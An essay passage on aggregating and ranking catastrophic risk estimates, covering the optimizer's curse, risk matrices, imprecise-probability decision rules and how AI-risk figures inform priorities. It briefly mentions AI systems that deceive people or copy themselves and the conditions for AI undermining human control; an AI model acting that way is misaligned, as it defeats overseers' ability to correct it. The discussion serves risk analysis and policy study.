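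The IAEA handles competing risks like these by adding rates instead of probabilities. If the dangers are constant over time, a 30% chance over fifty years corresponds to a rate of 0.71% a year, and a 40% chance to 1.02% a year. The combined rate is 1.73% a year, and 1 − e^(−0.0173 × 50) gives 58% again. The colony's 58% chance of dying divides between the causes in proportion to their rates, with about 24% for disease and 34% for rats.

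Two biologists could therefore report 30% and 24% for disease and both be right. The first is the chance that disease would kill the colony if there were no rats, and the second is the chance that disease will be what kills it. Figures of the first kind need the independence formula. Figures of the second kind already allow for competition between the risks, so they can be added. A planner who mixes the two kinds, or applies the formula to the second, will get the wrong total. The same ambiguity affects Ord's table. If his entries are the chances that each danger will be the one that destroys humanity's potential, the right total is 19.0%, not 17.8%.

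Elga, Zhu and Griffiths point out that the benefit of reducing one risk also depends on the others. Keeping rats off the island would cut the colony's risk from 58% to 30%, or by 28 percentage points. If someone had already eliminated the disease, keeping rats off would cut the risk by 40 points. The effect is very small when all the risks are close to zero, but a funder should not ignore it for risks of 30% or 40%.

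When at most one catastrophe can happen, the expected number of catastrophes equals the chance that one happens. The expected loss can still differ, because some catastrophes may be worse than others. According to *Total existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, a permanent collapse of civilisation might be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are far worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. So the chance of any existential catastrophe is a reasonable stand-in for the expected loss. But it is a poor way to judge a technology such as AI, because it leaves out the good that the technology might do.

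### How to report a total

A single figure for a whole portfolio leaves out most of what its readers need. The IAEA advises nuclear risk analysts to give managers the overall average along with its uncertainty, a breakdown by risk contributor, and any known bias in the estimates.

The range should show what happens when the main contributor changes. If Ord's AI entry could be three times too high or too low, his independent total runs from about 12% to 36%, even if every other entry is right. If all the entries could be wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the total runs from about 6% to 47%. The wider range is worth showing when one person made all the estimates, since someone who is too gloomy about AI may also be too gloomy about pandemics. Errors from separate teams using separate evidence would partly cancel out.

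Sometimes one row accounts for nearly all of the range in the total. Aird also lists Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 estimates of the chance that various dangers will permanently end civilisation or kill everyone within a hundred years. They gave AI 0–10%. Their figures for nuclear war, climate change and nanotechnology add up to 0.025%, so including AI gives a total between 0.025% and 10.025%. More research on the other three would hardly narrow that range.

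Subtotals by type of evidence keep the stronger estimates visible. For Ord's table, they might look like this:

| Main evidence | Entries | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| Records and physical models, plus judgment about survival | Asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, stellar explosions | 0.01% |
| Some records or models, but mostly judgment | Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics | 0.31% |
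| Judgment about known dangers | AI, engineered pandemics, other human-caused risks | 15.3% |
| Judgment about dangers nobody has identified | Unforeseen human-caused risks | 3.3% |

AI makes up just over half of the sum, and the bottom two rows make up 98%. Someone responsible for monitoring volcanoes can still find her subtotal and see whether it has changed, which she could not tell from "1 in 6" alone.

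The estimates also need to be equally cautious. Suppose two hazards each have a 1% chance of occurring, but the team studying one of them reports 5% to be on the safe side. The total becomes 6%, which is neither a best guess nor a safe upper limit, and five sixths of it seems to come from a hazard that is no more likely than the other. If the planner can't get a best guess from the cautious team, she should show its figure separately.

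Finally, all the rows have to assume the same response from governments and companies, and whoever publishes the total should state that assumption. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 allows for people taking the dangers more seriously as they become obvious. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the total at about 1 in 3.

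## Ranking risks whose estimates differ in quality

A funder can't tell from a total which risk to deal with first, so people usually sort the risks by probability or expected loss and start at the top. When some estimates are much noisier than others, the risks with noisy estimates tend to rank near the top whether or not they are among the largest.

### The optimizer's curse

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label and holds 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels can be wrong by up to about 20 in either direction. With errors the commenter generated at random, the nine labels ranged from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins, five fewer than the accurately labelled box holds.

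Even when errors are as likely to be negative as positive, the highest estimate probably has a large positive error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. In its simplest case, three options are equally good and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. With thirty options, it is about 2 too high.

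The overestimate shrinks only slowly as the true values move apart. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the top estimate is 0.54 too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from the 0.22 they had originally printed for their simulation.

For small probabilities, it makes more sense to measure errors in factors of ten. Suppose three risks each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten. The highest estimate will typically be about seven times too high, or 1 in 140. With thirty such risks, it will be about a hundred times too high, or 1 in 10.

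If all the estimates are equally noisy, the top entry may still be the best choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that the mistake is to expect too much from it. Unequal noise can make the choice itself wrong. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blogger called titotal simulated thirty charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half had estimates with errors four times as large as the other half's. The highest estimate belonged to the noisier half 93% of the time, but that charity was usually not the best. A donor who ignored the noisier half would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

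### Shrinking the noisy estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which means moving each estimate towards what you would have expected before seeing it, and moving it further the noisier it is. If the prior expectation is m with standard deviation s, and the estimate is x with an error of standard deviation e, the shrunk estimate is

m + w(x − m), where w = s²/(s² + e²)

Probabilities of disasters range over many orders of magnitude, so they are easier to work with as base-10 logarithms, where −3 means 1 in 1,000. Suppose a planner's prior has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, so she expects about two thirds of the risks on her list to lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Her estimate for an AI accident, elicited from experts, is 10%, with an error of 1 (a factor of ten). Her estimate for a flood, taken from records, is 3.2%, with an error of 0.2 (a factor of 1.6).

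| | AI accident (elicited) | Flood (recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10% | 3.2% |
| Its logarithm, x | −1 | −1.5 |
| Weight on the estimate, w | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Shrunk logarithm | −2 | −1.56 |
| Median after shrinkage | 1% | 2.8% |
| Mean after shrinkage | 3.8% | 3.1% |

Ranking the risks by their medians reverses the order. The flood looks nearly three times as likely as the AI accident, and there is a 73% chance that it is the larger risk.

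But a planner who wants to rank risks by expected loss needs the mean probabilities. After shrinkage, the logarithm of each probability still has a variance of v = we², and the mean is the median multiplied by 10^(1.15v). For the flood, v is 0.04, so the mean is a little above the median. For the AI accident, v is 0.5, so the mean is 3.8 times the median. If both disasters would do the same damage, the AI accident ranks first again.

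This second reversal depends on the shape of the curve. More than half of the 3.8% mean comes from an 8% chance that the true risk is above 10%. The curve also gives a little weight to impossible probabilities above 100%. Capping those at 100% lowers the mean to about 3.6%, still higher than the flood's. The planner can therefore correctly say both that the flood is probably the larger risk and that the AI accident has the larger expected loss.

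### Where the prior comes from

The order also depends on the prior. If the planner had started from 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the means would be 2.7% for the AI accident and 3.0% for the flood, and the flood would rank first on either measure. Nobody knows the typical size of a risk well enough to choose between those two priors.

She could take the prior from the list itself. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes a version of Smith and Winkler's method that uses the average of the estimates, and warns that a wrong prior spoils the correction. Whoever draws up the list then controls the prior. The geometric mean of Ord's eleven entries is about 1 in 2,600, and leaving out asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions raises it to about 1 in 215. With the same spread and error as before, Ord's 10% for AI shrinks to a median of 0.6% with the full list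 and 2.2% with the shorter one, a difference that reflects no new evidence about AI.

Shrinkage doesn't solve the reference class problem, because the prior depends on what AI is grouped with. People who worry about AI can fairly object to grouping it with exploding stars. A sceptic can reply that it belongs with earlier technologies that people thought would end the world, and that the prior should be even lower.

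The planner may also shrink an estimate twice. An expert who says 10% may have already allowed for how rarely such predictions come true. titotal makes a similar point about the charity evaluator GiveWell, which multiplies the main study result on deworming by 0.13 because that result rests largely on one experiment. Adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would partly count the same doubt again. The planner should ask each expert what probability she would have given for a typical new technology, and how much the details of this one changed her estimate.

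Analysts also have to guess how large the error is. An extreme estimate can be a sign of an unreliable method, as Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in a 2012 paper. *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, an online discussion of that paper, suggests that this could matter when funders compare AI safety research with cash transfers, because they know much less about the value of the research. Errors shared by all the estimates do less harm. If a forecaster overstates every risk by the same factor, her ranking is still right.

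Because shrinkage involves so many guesses, it is most useful for testing how much the ranking depends on the prior. The planner can rank the list using two or three priors that different readers would accept. If asteroids rank below floods every time, she can rely on that order. If AI moves between first and fifth, she should report that range instead of publishing only one of the rankings.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

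Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, such as the grid of likelihood and impact in the UK's National Risk Register. The cells in a risk matrix usually run from green for low risks to red for high ones.

Suppose a town has a 4.9% chance of a chemical leak that would kill 900 people and a 5.1% chance of a bridge collapse that would kill 110. The town's risk matrix has likelihood bands of 1–5% and 5–25%, and a single impact band for 100 to 1,000 deaths. Both risks fall in the same impact band, but the bridge collapse falls in the higher likelihood band, so it ranks above the leak even though its expected deaths are 5.6 and the leak's are 44.

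*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies an American military standard to two leaking fuel tanks. One leaks an ounce five times an hour, and the other leaks ten pounds once a week. The standard classifies both leaks as frequent but each one-ounce leak as negligible, so it rates the first tank "medium" and the second "high". Yet the first tank loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

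The risk analyst Tony Cox showed that choosing better colours can't fully solve this. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. Suppose probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is their product. Points of equal risk then form a curve that slopes downwards, because a lower probability needs a higher impact to give the same product. The borders between cells are vertical or horizontal, so the curves cut across them. If a red cell shares a border with a green one, some points in the green cell are therefore riskier than some in the red cell.

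A matrix that never ranks a green risk above a red one must therefore keep the two colours apart. It also can't have red cells in the bottom row or the left column, because a curve of low enough risk passes through the green corner cell and every other cell along those edges. Cox also requires that a small rise in probability and impact not turn green directly into red, and that equal risks share a colour as far as possible at the two extremes. The only three-colour scheme that meets all these requirements in a three-by-three matrix has green cells in the left column and bottom row, a red cell at the top right, and yellow cells elsewhere.

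Even that matrix can misrank risks. With three equal bands, a risk with a probability of 0.9 and an impact of 0.3 is green, while one with 0.4 for both is yellow, even though the first has the higher product of probability and impact (0.27 versus 0.16).

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common, as in most portfolios of catastrophes. Suppose each hazard's probability and impact add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two matrix divides both scales at 0.5. A hazard with an impact of 0.6 and a probability of 0.15 rates as medium, but its risk is 0.09. One with an impact of 0.4 and a probability of 0.35 rates as low, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a lower risk than every low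 one, so choosing between them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

Risk matrices do not always misrank real risks. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) plotted twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The most severe infections tended to be the rarest. Risks in the green cells differed by a factor of 1,000, but none was larger than any risk in a yellow cell. The matrix misranked risks only when the researchers added hypothetical infections that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

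Readers also have trouble with the scales. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,699 people in which a matrix was not always clearer than a paragraph of text. When each band was five times the one before, labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped people compare risks. Drawing larger cells for larger risks may also help a little, but according to the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, people who used such a matrix still got only 11 of 18 comparisons right.

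A planner with numerical estimates can plot each risk as a point on logarithmic scales of probability and loss, with lines to show its range. Points of equal expected loss then lie on straight diagonals, so readers can see which risks are larger and which are too uncertain to rank.

### Three rules for choosing between ranges

Some risks have no single probability that the evidence supports, only a range. Suppose a planner can prevent either a flood or an AI-caused power failure next year, and each would do the same damage. Her best estimates are 3% for the flood and 2% for the power failure. With medium confidence, she puts the flood at 2.8–3.2% and the power failure at 1–2.5%. With high confidence, she can say only 2–4% and 0.1–15%. Whichever disaster she prevents, she is left exposed to the other:

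| Rule | Risk left if she prevents the flood | Risk left if she prevents the power failure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2% | 3% | Prevent the flood |
| Worst case within the high-confidence range | 15% | 4% | Prevent the power failure |
| More confidence for higher stakes: small local disasters | 2.5% | 3.2% | Prevent the flood |
| More confidence for higher stakes: national disasters | 15% | 4% | Prevent the power failure |

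The main objection to expected value is that it needs a probability she doesn't have. A colleague with the same evidence might choose 4% for the power failure and reverse the decision. Defenders reply that she has to prevent one or the other, so she must act as though the power failure were more or less likely than the flood. If she states her 2%, others can at least see that the choice changes at 3% and argue about whether the probability is above or below that.

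The worst-case rule ranks each risk by only one end of its range. The power failure would rank first even if the planner thought 15% barely credible, and a department could attract money by claiming to know less. Supporters of the rule can reply that a range should include only values that someone can defend, and that guarding against the worst of those is reasonable when a mistake would be irreversible.

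She also has to apply the rule to the overall outcome. If she compared only the least that each programme could achieve, preventing the flood would remove at least 2% of risk and preventing the power failure at least 0.1%, so the same rule would lead her to prevent the flood. Judging decisions one at a time also causes trouble. Suppose an event has a probability between 10% and 80%. One bet loses £10 if it happens and wins £15 if it doesn't, and another wins £15 if it happens and loses £10 if it doesn't. In the worst case, the first has an expected loss of £5 and the second £7.50, so a cautious person would refuse each of them, even though together they win £5 whatever happens.

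Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes the rule in the last two rows, under which a probability judgement needs more confidence to count in a higher-stakes decision. The planner can use the narrow ranges when deciding for a village and the wide ones when deciding for a country. The strongest objection is that someone has to decide which probabilities belong at each confidence level and how much confidence each decision needs. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* found no principled way to do even the first. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends the rule as meeting the usual standards for rational choice. Engineers similarly demand larger safety margins for a dam than for a garden wall. A government could reduce the scope for abuse by fixing the levels before it sees the estimates.

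The rule is less useful when every risk on the list is a catastrophe. The stakes are then high in every row, so the planner would always use the widest ranges and get the same results as with the worst-case rule.

*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes a more permissive rule, maximality, which rejects an option only if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. The power failure could be either more or less likely than the flood, so this rule would allow the planner to prevent either. That fits the evidence, but she needs some other reason to choose between them.

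### Ranking what can be done

Each programme in that example removed the whole of one risk, but programmes usually remove only part of one, and the largest risk may be the hardest to reduce. Suppose AI accidents have an expected cost of £400 million a year and floods £100 million. If £10 million would prevent either 1% of the AI losses, saving £4 million, or 30% of the flood losses, saving £30 million, the flood programme is the better purchase even though AI is the larger risk. Once the best flood defences are in place, the next £10 million might prevent only another 2% of flood losses, which would make the AI programme the better purchase.

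The optimizer's curse applies to these savings too. If the 1% and the 30% are guesses, the top programme probably ranks first partly because a guess was optimistic. The planner should examine the leading programmes most closely before spending the money, and expect their estimated savings to fall as a result.

### When research beats protection

Gathering more information is also an action. Suppose a dam has a 2% chance of failing over the next ten years, an estimate well supported by the records of similar dams. Failure would cost £1 billion, and a £10 million repair would prevent it. The repair avoids an expected loss of £20 million, for a net expected gain of £10 million.

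The region's power grid also has new AI control software. Engineers think there is a 10% chance that the software has a serious fault. If it does, it has a 20% chance of causing a £1 billion failure over the same ten years. Without the fault, it is safe. The overall chance of failure is again 2%, so a list of risks would show the grid and the dam as equal. Replacing the software would cost £30 million and reduce expected losses by £20 million, so on present evidence it isn't worth doing.

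Now suppose a £2 million study could show for certain whether the fault exists. There is a 90% chance that it doesn't, in which case the planner does nothing. If it does, replacing the software costs £30 million and saves £200 million, a net gain of £170 million. The study is therefore worth 10% of £170 million, or £17 million, which leaves £15 million after its cost. If the planner can start only one project this year, she should choose the study over the dam.

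A similar study of the dam would be worth nothing, because engineers already know the risk well and no likely result would change the decision to repair it. The study of the grid is valuable because it could change what the planner does, provided she still has money to replace the software and gets the answer before the grid fails.

The study would also be worth less if it were less accurate. Suppose it finds a real fault 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. The chance that it correctly reports a fault is then 8% and the chance of a false alarm is 9%, so she has a 17% chance of paying for new software. The expected gain is 8% of £200 million minus 17% of £30 million, or £10.9 million. Subtracting the cost of the study leaves £8.9 million, which makes repairing the dam slightly better.

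Better estimates can be worth a large share of a budget when a funder has many options. In titotal's model, choosing the best of thirty charities would save about 180 lives per million dollars if all the estimates had the smaller errors, and about 90 if they all had the larger ones. A funder could therefore spend up to half her money on reducing the errors from the larger level to the smaller and still save as many lives.

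The value of research on AI risk depends heavily on the question. Another survey about extinction is unlikely to change what a funder does, since months of debate did little to narrow the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. A test of whether a particular safeguard stops an AI agent from disabling a power grid could give an answer within months, in time to inform the decision whether to buy it.

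## How AI risk figures are used to set priorities

A planner choosing between repairing a dam and studying a power grid needs a probability, a loss and a cost for each. The best-known rankings and rules for AI risk usually leave out at least one of these, often the probability.

### Rankings without a probability

80,000 Hours has listed AI and catastrophic pandemics as its top problems since 2016. It ranks problems by how large, neglected and solvable they are. The probability of an AI catastrophe affects how large the problem is, but the list doesn't include that probability.

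The organisation instead names the assumptions that most affect its ranking. It thinks that AGI could arrive soon and transform the world, that future generations matter, and that preventing extreme catastrophes is especially valuable. It is also willing to recommend work with a high expected benefit even if that work may achieve nothing. Global health and factory farming would rank higher for someone who rejected all of these assumptions. Someone who cared only about people alive today, but expected AGI by 2030, would plausibly still put AI and pandemics first.

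Priorities also depend heavily on funding gaps. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* rates a pandemic that kills over 100 million people in the next century about as likely as a large-scale nuclear war or more than 6°C of warming. It ranks pandemics above climate change partly because an engineered one could kill more people, and partly because the world spends about $1.6 trillion on climate and probably under $10 billion on preventing the worst pandemics. For AI, the organisation notes that only about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. Such gaps are easier to measure than the risks, but they can't justify a ranking by themselves, because people may neglect a danger for the good reason that it is small.

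80,000 Hours draws mainly on researchers and advisers in its own field, including Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. So if 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving both rank AI first, a planner shouldn't count that as two independent opinions.

As 80,000 Hours recounts, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement in 2023 that the world should prioritize preventing human extinction by AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 0.5% could sign it beside someone who put it at 30%. It also specifies extinction for AI but not for pandemics or nuclear war, and the choice of outcome can change how the risks rank. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth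 of humanity but less likely to kill everyone. A government can agree that all three dangers deserve attention without knowing how to divide money among them.

### Limits based on what a model can do

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), aviation regulators say that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, an aircraft type that flies 10 million hours a year would have one such failure about every hundred years. Engineers can work towards that limit because they have failure records for parts and can count the hours flown.

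AI companies usually set capability thresholds rather than rely on probability estimates. A company promises to add particular safeguards if a model can do a particular dangerous thing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies could decide this without agreeing on the chance of an attack.

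Capability thresholds are vague too. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift", a phrase for how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The phrase addresses the right concern, but two companies could apply it differently to the same test result. A government also can't use a threshold to determine whether the remaining risk is larger than the risk of a flood.

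The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to model how serious harms could come about and to estimate their probability and severity. They may express these estimates as a percentage range, a word such as "moderate" or a cell in a risk matrix. The levels at which they must act still depend mainly on what the AI model can do.

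American lawmakers have taken two approaches to loss of control over AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that California requires developers to identify and report such incidents, which can be done without forecasting them. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such incidents are. The Playbook gives no estimate that the department could use as a starting point.

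### A panel's probabilities for 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks over three rounds. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of a less tangible kind, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm by 2030. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

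| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With "pragmatic" safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

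Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They chose 10% as a convenient reference level, and small changes to the harm scale could move a risk above or below it.

The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. A larger panel would narrow them even if its members knew no more about AI. The averages can also hide disagreement. For example, the average for dangerous capabilities would be 21.5% if four fifths of the experts said 10% and the rest said 67.5%. The experts did disagree sharply about how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes.

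Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranges from 34 to 163, and comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that these experts have no track record as forecasters. The order also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth for severity.

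Despite the caveat about belief, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, compares the figures with regulatory limits. It argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", citing the dam-safety guidelines of two American agencies. Dam engineers apply such limits to probabilities based on inspections, records and models, as well as judgment.

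The conclusion could hold even if the panel's figures were ten times too high, because the remaining 1% chance of a million deaths within five years would still be far more than a dam regulator should accept. The argument is weaker if the experts were mostly thinking of financial losses.

### Adding up the panel's risks

A minister who reads that 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe will want to know the chance of at least one. If the risks are independent, it is at least 91%, using the table's five figures and 10% for each of the other thirteen:

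1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872 × 0.9^13) = 0.906

If we don't assume the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs could be anywhere from 21.5%, the largest single figure, to 100%. Saeri and colleagues did not assess this probability. They say readers shouldn't infer a high one from the separate figures, because the outcomes are probably linked.

The same event can appear in several rows, so adding up the 18 figures can overstate how many AI catastrophes the panel expects by 2030. The sum is at least 2.2, which would mean two or more expected catastrophes if each were counted only once. But suppose a company rushes to beat a rival and releases a model that can design pathogens, regulators fail to stop the release, and a terrorist uses the model to start a pandemic. That pandemic could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities,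 and weapons and cyberattacks. If every catastrophe appeared in four rows, a sum of 2.2 would mean 2.2/4, or 0.55, expected catastrophes, and the chance of at least one could be no higher than 55%.

The researchers chose their list of risks partly because its designers meant the categories not to overlap. They acknowledge that dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap in practice. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are also background causes that make other disasters more likely. A planner can't remove the double counting from the published averages, because nobody asked the experts how much of one category's probability also belonged in another. She would have to regroup the risks and ask the experts again.

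For a funder, the effect of safeguards matters more than the total. The experts thought pragmatic safeguards would cut the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half, and from dangerous capabilities by a little less than half. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so the experts may have imagined different policies. The study also gives no costs for the safeguards, so a funder can't tell which reduction is the best value.

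The study also doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the study's announcement, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If the experts would also have given about 21% to a catastrophic attack with or without AI, their figure for AI-enabled attacks might reflect only their expectation that attackers will use AI for most things by 2030.

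### Comparing the panel's threshold with natural disasters

The study's thresholds equate a million deaths with a $100 billion loss, which values each life at $100,000. Governments commonly use about $9 million per life. At that value, a million deaths would be a loss of $9 trillion, or 90 times the financial threshold.

At least four natural disasters passed the financial threshold in the twenty years from 2005 to 2024. Hurricanes Katrina (2005), Harvey (2017) and Ian (2022) each did more than $100 billion of damage, by official American estimates, and Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami did about $200 billion. At a rate of one every five years, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Four events are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval runs from 24% to 92%.

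The probability of a natural disaster costing over $100 billion in a five-year period is higher than the panel's probability of a catastrophe from any single AI risk. Even the bottom of the interval for the natural disaster, 24%, is above the panel's highest average. The panel's figures cover every kind of catastrophe, so its probability for a purely financial one can only be lower.

Natural disasters are not necessarily the greater danger, because part of the 21.5% is for outcomes such as a million deaths or a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which no hurricane could cause. Nobody asked the experts how much of their probability went to each kind of harm. To compare AI with hurricanes and earthquakes, a planner would need separate AI estimates for losses above $100 billion and for deaths above a million. COVID-19 belongs in both comparisons, since 80,000 Hours estimates that it cost over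 $10 trillion and most likely killed more than 20 million people.

### Two estimates in official language

Rewriting two earlier estimates in the styles of the IPCC and British intelligence shows what each one leaves out. The first is the tournament's median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, which was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The second is Rougier and colleagues' estimate of a 0.6% chance of a super-eruption per century, with an interval of 0.2% to 1.9%.

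| | IPCC style | British intelligence style |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction through AI by 2100 | There is limited evidence and low agreement on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. | There is a remote chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Our confidence is low, because this rests on opinions that differ widely. |
| Super-eruption in the next century | A super-eruption in the next century is extremely unlikely (medium confidence). | There is a remote chance of a super-eruption in the next century. Our confidence is moderate, because this rests on a geological record with known gaps. |

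The confidence grades for the eruption are a matter of judgment. "Extremely unlikely" (0–5%) covers the whole interval, while "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) would cover the central estimate but not the upper end.

The IPCC style makes it clear that the AI estimate isn't a measurement, but a minister can't tell from it whether experts mean 1 in a million or 1 in 3. With the intelligence style, she gets a probability, but it is the same for the AI and volcanic risks, even though the AI experts' figure is five times the volcanic one.

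Neither style shows that humanity would probably survive the eruption. A better entry for AI would be "extinction by 2100: 0.38–3%, the medians of two groups; limited evidence, low agreement", which keeps both the numbers and the warning in hardly more space.

### How two international assessments express uncertainty

Two assessments of AI resemble the IPCC's. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The United Nations set up a scientific panel, which published a preliminary report in July. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He also signed the 2023 statement, so the three documents are not independent.

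In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues give neither a probability nor a confidence grade. They write that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given how severe they would be. In the IPCC's terms, this is close to limited evidence and low agreement. The contributors include Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose using such probabilities in policy, and others who think extinction is plausible, so it would have been hard for them to agree on a number.

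The chapter is more useful on the conditions that would have to be met first. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues discuss the evidence for each condition, so a reader who doubts the danger can say which one she doubts, as she could with an event tree.

They also state firmly, based on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems can't cause a loss of control, partly because AI agents fail at long tasks. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could finish doubled every four to seven months, which would make the tasks three to eight times as long within a year. Completing longer tasks is only one of the abilities that a loss of control would require. Still,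 an assessment of AI should state its date as well as its confidence level, because even a well-supported finding can go out of date within a year.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses looser language. Its executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is compatible with any probability above zero. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio says that science currently can't guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but science can't guarantee the safety of research on dangerous viruses either, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't help rank the two risks.

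One proposal is for AI safety researchers to adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially when writing for the public. The argument is that researchers already use such words loosely, and that the IPCC has refined its terms over decades of work on an equally controversial subject. Researchers could still use plain numbers, which are often better. An acknowledged limitation is that the scale doesn't suit very small or very large probabilities.

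Common probability terms would help with claims about AI progress, where many probabilities are between 10% and 90%. They would help less with catastrophes, and readers misjudge the IPCC's terms even with the definitions in front of them. Printing the number in brackets after each term, as suggested in one response to the proposal, would solve most of this. AI researchers might gain more from the IPCC's grades for evidence and agreement, which the proposal leaves out. Researchers who wrote "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" would then at least have to state how much evidence there is and how far experts agree.

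### The case for acting without a precise figure

Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma", in which clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it. For example, a safeguard against rogue AI agents might take three years to build, while clear evidence that it is needed might appear only one year before a major accident. A government that waited for that evidence would finish the safeguard two years after the accident.

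A precise probability may also be unnecessary if one risk gets far less money than another. Suppose each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same share of its expected losses. The benefit of the next million pounds is then proportional to the risk's expected losses divided by current spending on it. If a country spends £5 billion a year on floods and £50 million on AI accidents, the next million does more good if spent on AI, unless AI's expected losses are less than a hundredth of those from floods. If a flood has a 3% chance and an AI accident would do the same damage, the break-even probability for AI is 0.03%. Someone who put the chance of an AI accident at 0.38% and someone who put it at 3% would therefore both spend the money on AI.

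This is the strongest reason for a funder to act while experts disagree by a factor of eight. Its weak point is the assumption about how much risk doubling the number of AI safety researchers would remove. Engineers can calculate the effect of a higher flood wall, but nobody has comparable evidence for this assumption. The evidence dilemma is a reason to start early, but it applies to every poorly understood danger and doesn't show how much to spend on AI risk.

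### The case that soft figures crowd out better-known risks

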